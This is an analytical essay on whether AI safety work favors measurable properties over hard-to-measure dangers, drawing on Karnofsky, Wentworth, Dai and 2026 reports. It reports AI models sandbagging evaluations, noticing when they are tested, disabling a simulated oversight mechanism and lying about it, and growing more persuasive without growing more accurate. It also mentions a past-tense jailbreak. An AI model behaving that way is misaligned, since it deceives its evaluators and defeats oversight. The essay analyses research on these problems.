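# Does favoring checkable safety properties neglect the dangers that cannot be measured?

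## What checkable safety properties are and what is in dispute

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their models (the trained programs behind products such as chatbots) before releasing them, and much of what outsiders know about a model's safety comes from those tests. Some questions are easier to test than others. A company can check whether its model refuses harmful requests by writing five hundred of them, sending each to the model and counting the refusals. Anyone else with the same list and the same model will get roughly the same count. Nobody has a similar list for checking whether the model would act against its operators if it had the access to do so and a fair chance of getting away with it. The company could stage that situation, but the model might behave well only because something in the test revealed that it was staged.

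Researchers, companies and regulators tend to prefer questions like the one about refusal because people can compare the answers, publish them and write rules around them. Some company commitments already depend on such answers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models grow more capable. These plans typically commit the company to extra precautions once a model crosses some threshold, so somebody has to measure whether it has. Critics say the preference for what can be measured leaves the worst dangers unattended. Defenders say that progress on tractable problems adds up, and that a rule doesn't constrain anyone if nobody can check whether it is followed.

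### Terms

A *checkable property* is one that an agreed procedure, such as a test, an audit or a proof, can establish with a result that others can reproduce. Whether a model refuses the five hundred requests on a given list is checkable, but whether it is harmless is not. Regulators also care about reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so that other people can validate them.

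The refusal count is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of what they care about, which here is whether the model helps anyone do harm. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. So a model could refuse every request on the list and still answer the same requests in the past tense.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a *benchmark* is a standardized, reusable evaluation, usually a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. A model's *capabilities* are what it can do and how well, and its *propensities* are what it tends to do. Writing a working computer virus on request takes a capability, while slipping one into a customer's software unasked would also take a propensity. Capabilities are easier to test because one success shows that the model has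 the capability. One failure shows much less, since a better prompt might have worked. Good behavior never settles a question about propensity the way one success settles a question about capability. A thousand honest answers are decent evidence about the next answer in similar circumstances, but the circumstances people worry about are usually different.

An *unmeasured danger* is a way of causing serious harm that no accepted test now tracks, whether or not anyone could build such a test. The most often cited example is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

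### Why a danger goes unmeasured

Some dangers cannot be measured yet because nobody has built a test for them. For example, people who hand more of their decisions to AI might gradually lose the ability to make those decisions, or to oversee the systems that make them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of human autonomy in dealings with AI, and no working method for detecting its erosion across a whole society. They also call society-wide erosion highly speculative.

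In other cases people know roughly what the test would be, but it is too slow or too expensive. Learning what years of conversation with an AI companion do to a person requires following people for years, and developers will have replaced the model several times before the results come in. Some evidence accumulates only after release. One medical study found unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had strong benchmark scores. Testing can also be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help with certain steps in making a weapon, evaluators may have to prompt it to carry them out.

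The most awkward case is when the thing being tested can alter the result. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory testing, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but AI models can develop similar behavior without anyone intending it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and performing below its ability on a test *sandbagging*. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. During one such evaluation, OpenAI's model o3 produced written reasoning about whether it was being tested and whether to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". These are laboratory findings, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behavior may not carry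 over to ordinary use. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often than before.

The remedy depends on which of these obstacles a danger presents. Researchers can invent a missing test, and they can run a slow one if they have enough time and money. But a model that behaves differently when tested makes existing tests less trustworthy, including ones that worked well on weaker models. The EU code addresses this problem by having signatories commit to using techniques that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

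### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of the difficulty in his Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He begins by wishing that AI safety research were more like car safety research. A carmaker crashes test cars and gets a good, if imperfect, idea of what happens in a real crash. If it misses a fault, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents and a recall. Some AI safety work is like this, and Karnofsky gives the example of toxic language, which is fairly straightforward to test for. He then gives four reasons why the dangers he worries about most are different.

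The *Lance Armstrong problem* takes its name from the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while rivals were caught doping, and whose own doping investigators established only years after the last win. Imagine that developers change how they train a model and then see fewer incidents of deception. The model may have become less deceptive. It may have become better at deceiving, so that the developers notice less of it. Or it may have become better at judging when it would be caught, and now deceives only when it wouldn't be. All three produce the same falling count. (Karnofsky thinks the last of these could even be useful, if audits were common enough that a model could rarely expect to escape them.)

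In Shakespeare's play, King Lear's two elder daughters flatter him until he has given them his kingdom. The *King Lear problem* is that developers observe a model while they have the power to modify it or shut it down, but want to know how it would behave without that power over it. The comparison with Volkswagen doesn't hold here, because investigators could test a car on a real road, but nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity to disempower people to see whether it takes it.

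*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes the *lab mice problem*. When Karnofsky wrote the essay, hardly any AI system could deceive its supervisors in a way worth investigating, so safety research resembled human medicine with only mice to experiment on. Karnofsky expected this to be temporary, and it is now the most dated part of the essay. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These examples are relatively simple, but they show that researchers can now observe the behavior in existing models.

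The last is the *first contact problem*. AI systems might become so much more capable than people that nobody has much idea what to test for. Such systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or change their own internal workings so that attempts to read them give misleading results. Methods that had worked until then could fail without any visible sign. Karnofsky is not confident either that this will happen or that it won't.

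Of the four problems, only the lab mice problem gets easier as AI improves, and the others, if anything, get worse. But the essay is about how hard the testing is, and it gives no reason to think that people spend too much effort on the easy tests. The critics base that complaint on older ideas.

### Three older ideas about measurement

The *streetlight effect* is searching where looking is easy instead of where the thing is likely to be. The term comes from a joke, dating back at least to the 1920s, about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke as a warning about method in his 1964 book *The Conduct of Inquiry*, and retold it in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Kaplan, 1980). John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has used it to criticize that field. *In Defense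 of the Streetlight* (4gravitons, 2019), a science blog post, defends searching where the light is. It concedes that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one. But it argues that scientists, unlike the drunk, build technology, and that the spaces they search are so large that they need new ideas and equipment before they can search properly.

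*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems are optimized against it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," but this is too absolute. How much value a measure loses depends on how closely it tracked the real goal and how strong the optimization is. Optimization in AI training is strong. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

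The third idea, about organizations, comes from the historian Jerry Muller. In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, Muller (2018) defines *metric fixation* as the belief that good management means replacing the judgment of experienced people with standardized measures, then rewarding or punishing people by their scores. A review on the blog Reading the Markets (2018) lists the distortions Muller describes, starting with measuring whatever is easiest to measure. In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) writes that some surgeons refuse difficult cases when their success rates become public, and that teachers drill the parts of English and math that appear on the test at the expense of music and civics. Muller thinks measurement can be useful, as when a police department uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars. But when officers' promotions depend on the same numbers, some officers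 stop recording crimes.

### Four claims

The charge that favoring checkable properties neglects unmeasured dangers runs several claims together. They can be true or false separately:

1. Effort follows measurability. People put more work into a safety problem when they can score their progress on it.
2. This takes effort from unmeasured dangers. The name for that is *displacement*.
3. Passed tests create *false assurance*, meaning confidence about dangers that the tests did not cover.
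4. The balance of effort should therefore change.

More work on measurable safety properties does not have to mean less work on other dangers. If a company hires ten people to test refusals with money it would otherwise have spent on advertising, it takes nothing away from work on loss of control. Muller's teachers, however, have a fixed number of hours in the school day, so time spent on the test comes out of other subjects. AI safety resembles the school to the extent that work on measurable properties and work on other dangers need the same scarce researchers, computing power or executives' attention.

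False assurance and displacement can each occur without the other. Even if a company divided its safety budget perfectly, its customers or a minister could still take a good refusal score to mean the whole model is safe. A field could also underfund research on unmeasured dangers while everyone in it remained appropriately worried about them.

The factual claims don't settle whether the balance should change. Someone might accept all of them and still leave the balance alone, because nobody knows how to spend more money usefully on dangers that can't be measured. Someone else might deny that work on checkable properties displaces any work on unmeasured dangers, and still want more work on those dangers because they have always received too little.

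Critics emphasize different claims. Wentworth mainly complains that researchers put their effort into what they can measure. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, calls a problem *legible* when decision makers can see and understand it and *illegible* when they cannot, and argues that solving the legible problems can raise the danger from the illegible ones. Muller claims that displacement happens, but he is writing about schools, hospitals and companies. Karnofsky comes closest to the claim about false assurance because he expects AI systems to look safer than they are.

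Some defenders are researchers who expect work on tractable problems to produce the tools that harder ones need. 4gravitons says something similar about science in general. People who write and enforce rules want checkable properties because, without a reproducible test, a regulator and a company may never agree on whether the company has complied. They don't necessarily ignore dangers that can't be measured. The EU code requires every company that signs it to assess four risks, including loss of control, and the same companies promise that their model evaluations will be reproducible.

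## The argument that research drifts toward problems with quick results

John Wentworth makes a blunt case that researchers favor problems whose results they can measure. He had hoped that AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, would settle on a shared framework and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He attributes this partly to who stays in the field and partly to how researchers respond psychologically to hard problems.

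### Who keeps getting funded

Wentworth imagines two recent computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training program or get a short grant. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers are misleading. Bob works on *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She concludes, correctly in Wentworth's view, that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results. Wentworth thinks they don't help solve any important problem, but Bob can show them to people, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

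Research can drift this way even if everyone is honest. A funder can easily see whether Bob has produced something but can hardly tell whether it improves humanity's chances, so the funder judges him by what he has produced. If enough funders do the same, most of the people left in the field will be working on problems that yield results quickly.

Wentworth adds a special case in which the head of an AI company wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks that safety is incompatible with racing. Another has a view that permits racing if read loosely, and the company adopts a distorted version of that view. Here the company selects for convenience. It could do so even if both advisers' views were equally easy to test, so examples of this wouldn't show that effort goes to what is easier to measure.

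### An example with numbers

Suppose 200 people enter the field. Half work on an easy problem and all get results within months, while the other half work on a hard problem and get none. Each year, 80% of the people with results stay in the field, compared with 40% of those without. After three years, about 51 people (100 × 0.8³) remain on the easy problem and about 6 (100 × 0.4³) on the hard one, so 89% of those remaining work on the easy problem.

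The value of the two problems appears nowhere in this calculation. The answer is 89% if the hard problem is the only one that matters, and also 89% if it is a waste of time. What drives it is the ratio between the two rates of staying. The easy problem gains on the hard one by a factor of 0.8/0.4, or 2, every year, which after three years turns an even split into eight to one. The rates are invented, and other assumptions give quite different answers:

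| Assumption | Left on easy problem | Left on hard problem | Share on easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| 60% of those without results stay, instead of 40% | 51 | 22 | 70% |
| 180 of the 200 start on the hard problem | 10 | 12 | 47% |
| People who give up on the hard problem switch to the easy one | 118 | 6 | 95% |
| 95% of those with results stay, and 85% of those without | 86 | 61 | 58% |

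A real field also takes in new people. If 200 arrive every year, split evenly, the easy problem's share levels off at 75%. If each year's intake is a quarter larger than the last, the share levels off at about 65%, because many people arrived too recently for selection to have much effect.

The example probably overstates how many people leave. MATS, one of the training programs Wentworth mentions, says in its call for summer 2026 applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It has had 446 fellows over four years. In a 2024 survey of the first four cohorts, Richards found that 78% of 72 respondents were still doing alignment work, some of them independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, and people who had left the field were presumably less likely to answer. But even if everyone who didn't reply had left, about 36% of alumni would still be doing alignment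 work, compared with 29% after three years in the example.

The last row of the table, where 74% of the original 200 remain, is closer to the reported figures, and in that row the easy problem gets only 58%. However, both MATS figures count a person who drops a hard problem for an easy one as having stayed, so Alice would probably count as a success. If Wentworth is right about the field, much of the drift must come from people changing topics within it, and retention figures don't measure that.

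### Turning away from a blank wall

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers seem to move toward easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, so researchers couldn't fix it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds her mind goes back to something easier.

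Carol justifies working on the easier problem after she has chosen it. She might add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She might say that the easier version makes useful progress at the margin, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she just doesn't consider whether her work helps with much more capable systems, because the people around her treat it as useful.

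This seems hard to test. Some researchers have presumably thought carefully about the hard problem and decided that progress at the margin is the best they can offer, and they would describe their work the same way Carol does. Wentworth says that a person argued out of one rationalization will promptly find another, so being able to answer every objection can't count in a researcher's favor. The story may well describe some people, but we can't tell from it how many.

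He thinks people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc tend to see how to make progress on problems where others are stuck, and that the field has recruited mainly through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members mostly lack that background. He therefore wants to recruit people with those skills and give them a community largely separate from the existing one.

### What researchers work on

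All this explains why most researchers would work under the streetlight, but Wentworth says he will "mostly take" it as given that they do. He estimates that answering every researcher's defense of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and he refers readers to arguments elsewhere.

*What Just Happened*, a 2026 essay on the history of alignment research by a former DeepMind researcher, makes a similar complaint and supports it with examples from machine learning. Until recently, theorists of reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly studied the unrealistically simple case in which a table can list every situation the system might meet, because theorems about that case were easier to prove. Statistical learning theory spent decades on models with few adjustable parameters relative to their data, work that explains little about how neural networks generalize. The essay attributes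 these "strong streetlight effects" to the pressure to publish, though less confidently in the second example. In both examples the checkable results were mathematical proofs, which suggests that theorists can drift toward what they can check just as people who run benchmarks can.

Two sizable counts now cover AI safety itself. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, lists papers and posts from the year to the end of November 2025 by research agenda. It has 772 entries, excluding the separate lists for individual companies, though the same work can appear under more than one agenda.

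| Area | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling the behavior of current models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability (studying models' internal workings) | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Multiple AI systems, and whose values to align them with | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

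Arb Research lists 57 evaluation entries on red-teaming, which means attacking current models to see what they do. It lists 7 on scheming, where a model pursues its own objective while pretending to comply, and 3 on whether models can copy themselves.

The larger and newer count is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or *control*, which means getting useful work from models that may be trying to subvert safety measures. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what agency and goals are, fell from 17.6% of safety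 papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

Agent foundations' share of papers fell from 6 out of 34 in 2020 to 8 out of 1,282 in 2025, as work on the subject stayed about the same size while other work grew enormously. These counts fit the pattern Wentworth describes less well than the fall in share alone does. They are more consistent with newcomers choosing other problems than with researchers abandoning agent foundations, and they don't show that the newcomers would otherwise have worked on it.

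Conference papers are also a poor sample of work on the worst dangers. Silva's count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. It includes 2 papers on control from six years, whereas Arb Research lists 22 items on control from one year.

And any count of publications misses the people Wentworth is most concerned about. In the example with 200 newcomers, half the field works on the hard problem during the first year, yet a count of papers would find nobody there. Arb Research is candid about this, and says that despite trying to include early-stage work it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". (A commenter also found made-up titles among its entries, in a section on neglected approaches as it happens.)

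Counting staff would avoid that difficulty, but the available numbers are rough. Arb Research's staff estimate for one smaller agenda, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, is "2-20". It estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are "in some sense" adjusting models' outputs through training, which is also how companies make their products usable. Yet its lists have only 18 entries for that work, compared with 44 for sparse coding, an interpretability technique that tries to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts. Ranking topics by papers can therefore give very different results from ranking them by people.

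The field also looks less negligent when its work is sorted by the problem it is meant to solve. The reviewers guessed which of thirteen core alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. By their count, 29 agendas address the danger that goals learned in training carry over badly to new situations, and 26 address the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. The second is close to the main problem that critics say people neglect. Six agendas address the difficulty of building a system that doesn't resist correction. None addresses the possibility that any plan sufficient to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to check. That gap may suggest neglect, but the review leaves out most work on strategy and policy, where such plans would come up. Wentworth could also reply that a stated aim proves little, since Carol would say her work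 helps with the hard problem too.

Even a perfect count would not establish the cause. Most machine learning papers use automated metrics whatever their subject, and Silva compares safety only with AI ethics, where the figure is 69%. From 2020 to 2025, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva connects the shift to the arrival of chat models. Companies with millions of users would have a commercial reason to stop their models from misbehaving even if success were hard to measure. *What Just Happened* offers another explanation, that Open Philanthropy's grants and the ideas of people around it shaped the field.

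A count also cannot show that 8% for theory is too little. That judgment depends on what one thinks more theory would achieve, and people who disagree about this find different things missing. *What Just Happened* describes agent foundations as the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, but describes interpretability, the largest category in Silva's count, as having some promise. Silva instead complains that safety research ignores racial harm, which only 8 of the 2,182 papers mention.

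### When leaving is reasonable

Wentworth grants that even if the selection model is correct, the easy problems could still be the ones people should work on. Selection for quick results is weak evidence of whether the results are worth having. Critics need a separate argument that Bob's work is useless, and defenders of incremental research dispute that it is.

Alice's decision may also be right. A researcher has only so many years, and she may use them better on a less important problem where she can make progress than on a more important one where she can't. Wentworth agrees that Alice is making no progress, but he worries about what happens when everyone in her position decides the same way. If fifty people need to fail at a hard problem before one makes progress, each of the fifty can have good reason to leave early, and the problem will stay unsolved. If nobody can make progress on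 it yet, the six who remain in the example may be too many.

Researchers can't easily tell these cases apart while they are working on a problem. In the discussion under *What Just Happened*, one commenter doubts that intelligence is simple enough to have theories like those of physics. The author replies that physics must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and that people can't easily distinguish a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. That is a fair reason not to give up too soon, but it would also justify working on a hopeless problem indefinitely.

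Another reply is that quick results help researchers find out when they are wrong. If one of Bob's small experiments fails, he learns something. Someone who reasons for years without testing anything may build on an early mistake. *What Just Happened* admires the online community in which much early alignment theory developed, but concedes that it often treated informal, abstract arguments as far more decisive than they were. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pioneer of agent foundations, which by his account planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. The essay's author questions how long that plan lasted, and says it would have failed gracefully because its first step was to solve the theory, and the institute would not have been pouring money and computing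 power into systems it didn't understand.

That defense concerns the harm done by a failed theory. It doesn't help a funder decide whether a researcher with nothing to show after three years is off to a slow start or at a dead end. Wentworth says the physicists he has met are making progress on the hard problems, but Bob also felt he was making progress, and Wentworth thinks Bob was wrong.

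## The argument that solving visible problems can raise the danger

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some safety work can do harm by succeeding, whereas Wentworth thinks that work on easy problems mostly achieves nothing. Dai says that before the idea came to him, he had been puzzled that he felt bad when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, since he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He decided that he actually wanted more people working on problems that decision makers don't yet understand.

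### The argument

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system, or to let others deploy it, while they can see that a safety problem remains open.
2. Solving a problem they can see therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders don't wait for problems they can't see, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable.
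5. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this cost, and the most valuable work is making them legible, because leaders will then wait for them too.

Dai ranks explaining an obscure problem above trying to solve it directly, partly because a company's leaders are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't understand. He admits that legibility comes in degrees and treats it as all or nothing only to keep the argument simple.

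His examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that announces a desire to wipe out humanity. He gave no illegible examples in the post because he thought most readers would dismiss any example as not a real problem, though he later published a list. His worry is reasonable, but without examples, readers of the post have to take the existence of serious hidden problems largely on trust. He did offer one candidate in the discussion below the post: decision makers probably don't realize they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see.

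Legibility and checkability are different properties. A minister can understand that a model might deceive its evaluators even though no reliable test for this exists. The reverse is also possible, when a model passes a reproducible test that the minister doesn't understand. The two properties often go together, though, because a test score is one of the easiest ways to show a leader that a problem exists or that somebody has fixed it.

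Solving visible problems could lead a company to deploy sooner even if the work took no resources from research on hidden ones, for example because the money came from its advertising budget. This could happen even if its leaders read every test correctly. They might correctly conclude that every problem they know about is solved, but mistakenly assume there are no others.

### Ten years or five

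Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and leaders will deploy as soon as someone solves a visible one. If the visible problem takes ten years, the chance that researchers have also solved the hidden one by then is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If extra work on the visible problem cuts this to five years, the chance falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

The extra work has raised existential risk by 24 percentage points with no offsetting gain in safety, because these leaders would never have deployed AI with the visible problem unsolved. People would get the benefits of AI five years sooner, but Dai counts only existential risk.

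The result is different if leaders do not wait but deploy at year five whatever happens, and either problem leads to disaster if it is still unsolved. The extra work on the visible problem then raises the chance of avoiding disaster from zero to 41%, because without it that problem would still be unsolved at year five. Researchers get five years to work on the hidden problem either way, so the extra work has no downside.

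Most people would put the probability that leaders wait somewhere between zero and one. If it is *h*, the extra work changes the chance of a good outcome by 41 × (1 − *h*) − 24 × *h* percentage points. That is negative only when *h* is above about 63%. The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Hidden problems solved by year 5 | Hidden problems solved by year 10 | Extra work does harm if the chance that leaders wait is above |
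|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden problem, 10% chance a year | 41% | 65% | 63% |
| One hidden problem, 1% chance a year | 5% | 10% | 51% |
| One hidden problem, 50% chance a year | 97% | 99.9% | 97% |
| As in the top row, but the visible problem leads to disaster only half the time | 41% | 65% | 46% |
| Three separate hidden problems, each with a 10% chance a year | 7% | 28% | 25% |

The number of hidden problems makes a large difference. If there are three, and researchers must solve all of them, they are about four times as likely to succeed in ten years as in five. So someone who suspects that many serious problems are still hidden has more reason to accept Dai's conclusion. This suspicion is hard to confirm or refute, because nobody can count unnoticed problems.

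Dai's advice to make hidden problems legible holds up better than his warning about visible ones. If leaders wait until every problem they can see is solved, exposing the only hidden problem makes them wait for that one too, so the chance that they deploy before solving it falls to zero. If they deploy at year five regardless, exposing the problem can still attract researchers. Raising the yearly chance of a solution from 10% to 20% would raise the chance of solving it within five years from 41% to 67%.

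Dai's argument implies that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful partway through. Once leaders understand a problem, they will hold AI back until it is solved, so the people working on it should consider moving to a more obscure one. He applies this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has turned from research to public outreach. He thinks it focuses too much on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. If someone then made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no remaining reason to hold AI back, even though other serious problems were still unsolved.

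### "Good things are good"

Wentworth shares some of Dai's worries but distrusts this form of argument, that people shouldn't make a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. He says the standard reply is "good things are good", though he doesn't fully endorse it. One could keep the improvement and try to change the bad response.

Dai answers that the same reply would excuse research on AI capabilities, because a more capable AI is also good if everyone else makes it safe before deploying it and then keeps it secure. Wentworth sees a difference, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous. Dai asks about theorists whose work only helps others build it.

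Dai's answer is an effective reply to anyone who already thinks capabilities research is harmful, including many of his readers. But it shows only that an improvement can sometimes do harm through other people's decisions. How often solving a visible safety problem causes such harm depends on what leaders would have done if it had stayed unsolved.

A related objection is that research on a problem can show that it remains unsolved. One commenter points to research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. If attacks keep beating defenses, the research gives policymakers a reason to be more cautious. Dai's argument applies only to work that makes a visible problem look solved, and plenty of safety research does the opposite.

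### Problems that must come first

In a footnote, Dai attributes a more constructive objection to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Researchers may need to solve visible problems before they can solve some obscure ones. For example, they may have to learn to align current models before they can align systems far more capable than their supervisors. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer, could then be worth doing for what researchers learn from it.

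Dai would dispute how much the harder problem depends on the easier one and how promising the existing approaches to the harder one are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The earlier numbers show when the objection works. Suppose nobody can start on the hidden problem until someone has solved the visible one. If leaders wait for the visible problem to be solved and then take three years to deploy, researchers get three years on the hidden problem, and a 27% chance of solving it, whether the visible one took five years or ten. Contrary to Dai, hurrying does no harm in this case, but it doesn't help either. If leaders will deploy at year ten regardless, solving the visible problem at year five instead of year eight leaves five years for the hidden one instead of two, which raises the chance of solving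 it from 19% to 41%.

So a strict prerequisite removes the harm Dai worries about, but solving it sooner helps only if leaders don't move their date forward to match. A looser dependency makes the objection stronger. If researchers learn useful things from current models long before leaders consider those models safe, they can start work on the hidden problem early and make good use of the wait.

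The payoff from working on current models first also depends on having time left afterward for the harder problems. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Someone can accept that forecast and still believe that progress on current models is a prerequisite for solving the harder problems. But if the forecast is right, that progress will be of little use for the harder problems unless the pause happens.

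Another commenter argues that Dai compares legible and illegible problems while holding everything else equal, including how easy they are to make progress on. In practice, a danger often becomes legible because researchers can now produce it in an experiment. They can then also start testing remedies, so it would be odd to abandon the problem at that point. Dai could reply that many more people will then want to work on it, so each newcomer adds less.

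### Visible progress that makes hidden problems worse

Wentworth reaches a conclusion close to Dai's without using the premise about leaders. He says he worries that the usual ways of making progress on visible problems make the hidden ones worse, and he doesn't worry much about that progress giving people unfounded confidence. His main example is training on human feedback. Bengio and colleagues' report describes an experiment in which such training made wrong answers more convincing, which suggests how hidden problems could get worse.

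This variant holds even if leaders ignore safety. Suppose they deploy at year five regardless, and the technique that fixes the visible problem also halves researchers' yearly chance of solving the hidden one, from 10% to 5%. The chance of having solved it by year five then falls from 41% to 23%.

But Wentworth's claim is about particular techniques, so it has to be shown for each one. Training that rewards a model whenever a human rater likes its answer plausibly teaches the model to deceive its supervisors, but a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't obviously do so. Evidence against training on human feedback therefore doesn't count against work on visible problems in general, whereas Dai's argument would if its premises were true.

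### Do leaders wait?

Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders wait at all. One called the idea that they do "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" incident. Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

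When a commenter argued that companies release software with known faults and patch it later, Dai replied that the argument still holds for whichever safety problems do delay deployment. This makes the premise true by definition, but how many such problems there are and how long leaders will wait for solutions are still factual questions. Several events in 2026 bear on them.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress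 by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

This is the best evidence for Dai's premise. A leader saw open problems and held back because of them. It also fits the next step of the argument, since the sooner Anthropic's staff improve alignment and security, the sooner training can start.

However, the delay may be worth much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect a little. In the example with a 10% yearly chance, adding six weeks to five years would raise the chance of solving the hidden problem from 41.0%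 to 41.7%. Adding three days would raise it by about 0.05 percentage points.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland expects this to do more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps doing it while AI takes over AI research. Full automation of that research would then come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay in their title would add only about two percentage points in the example.

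Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by waiting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what leaders do when waiting clearly means giving up a lot.

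A week earlier, Axios had published a less reassuring report, based on more than two dozen sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The companies hadn't released those models, as Dai's premise predicts. But employees who knew the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In Dai's terms, a problem that is legible to a company's researchers can still be illegible to the people who decide whether to release a model.

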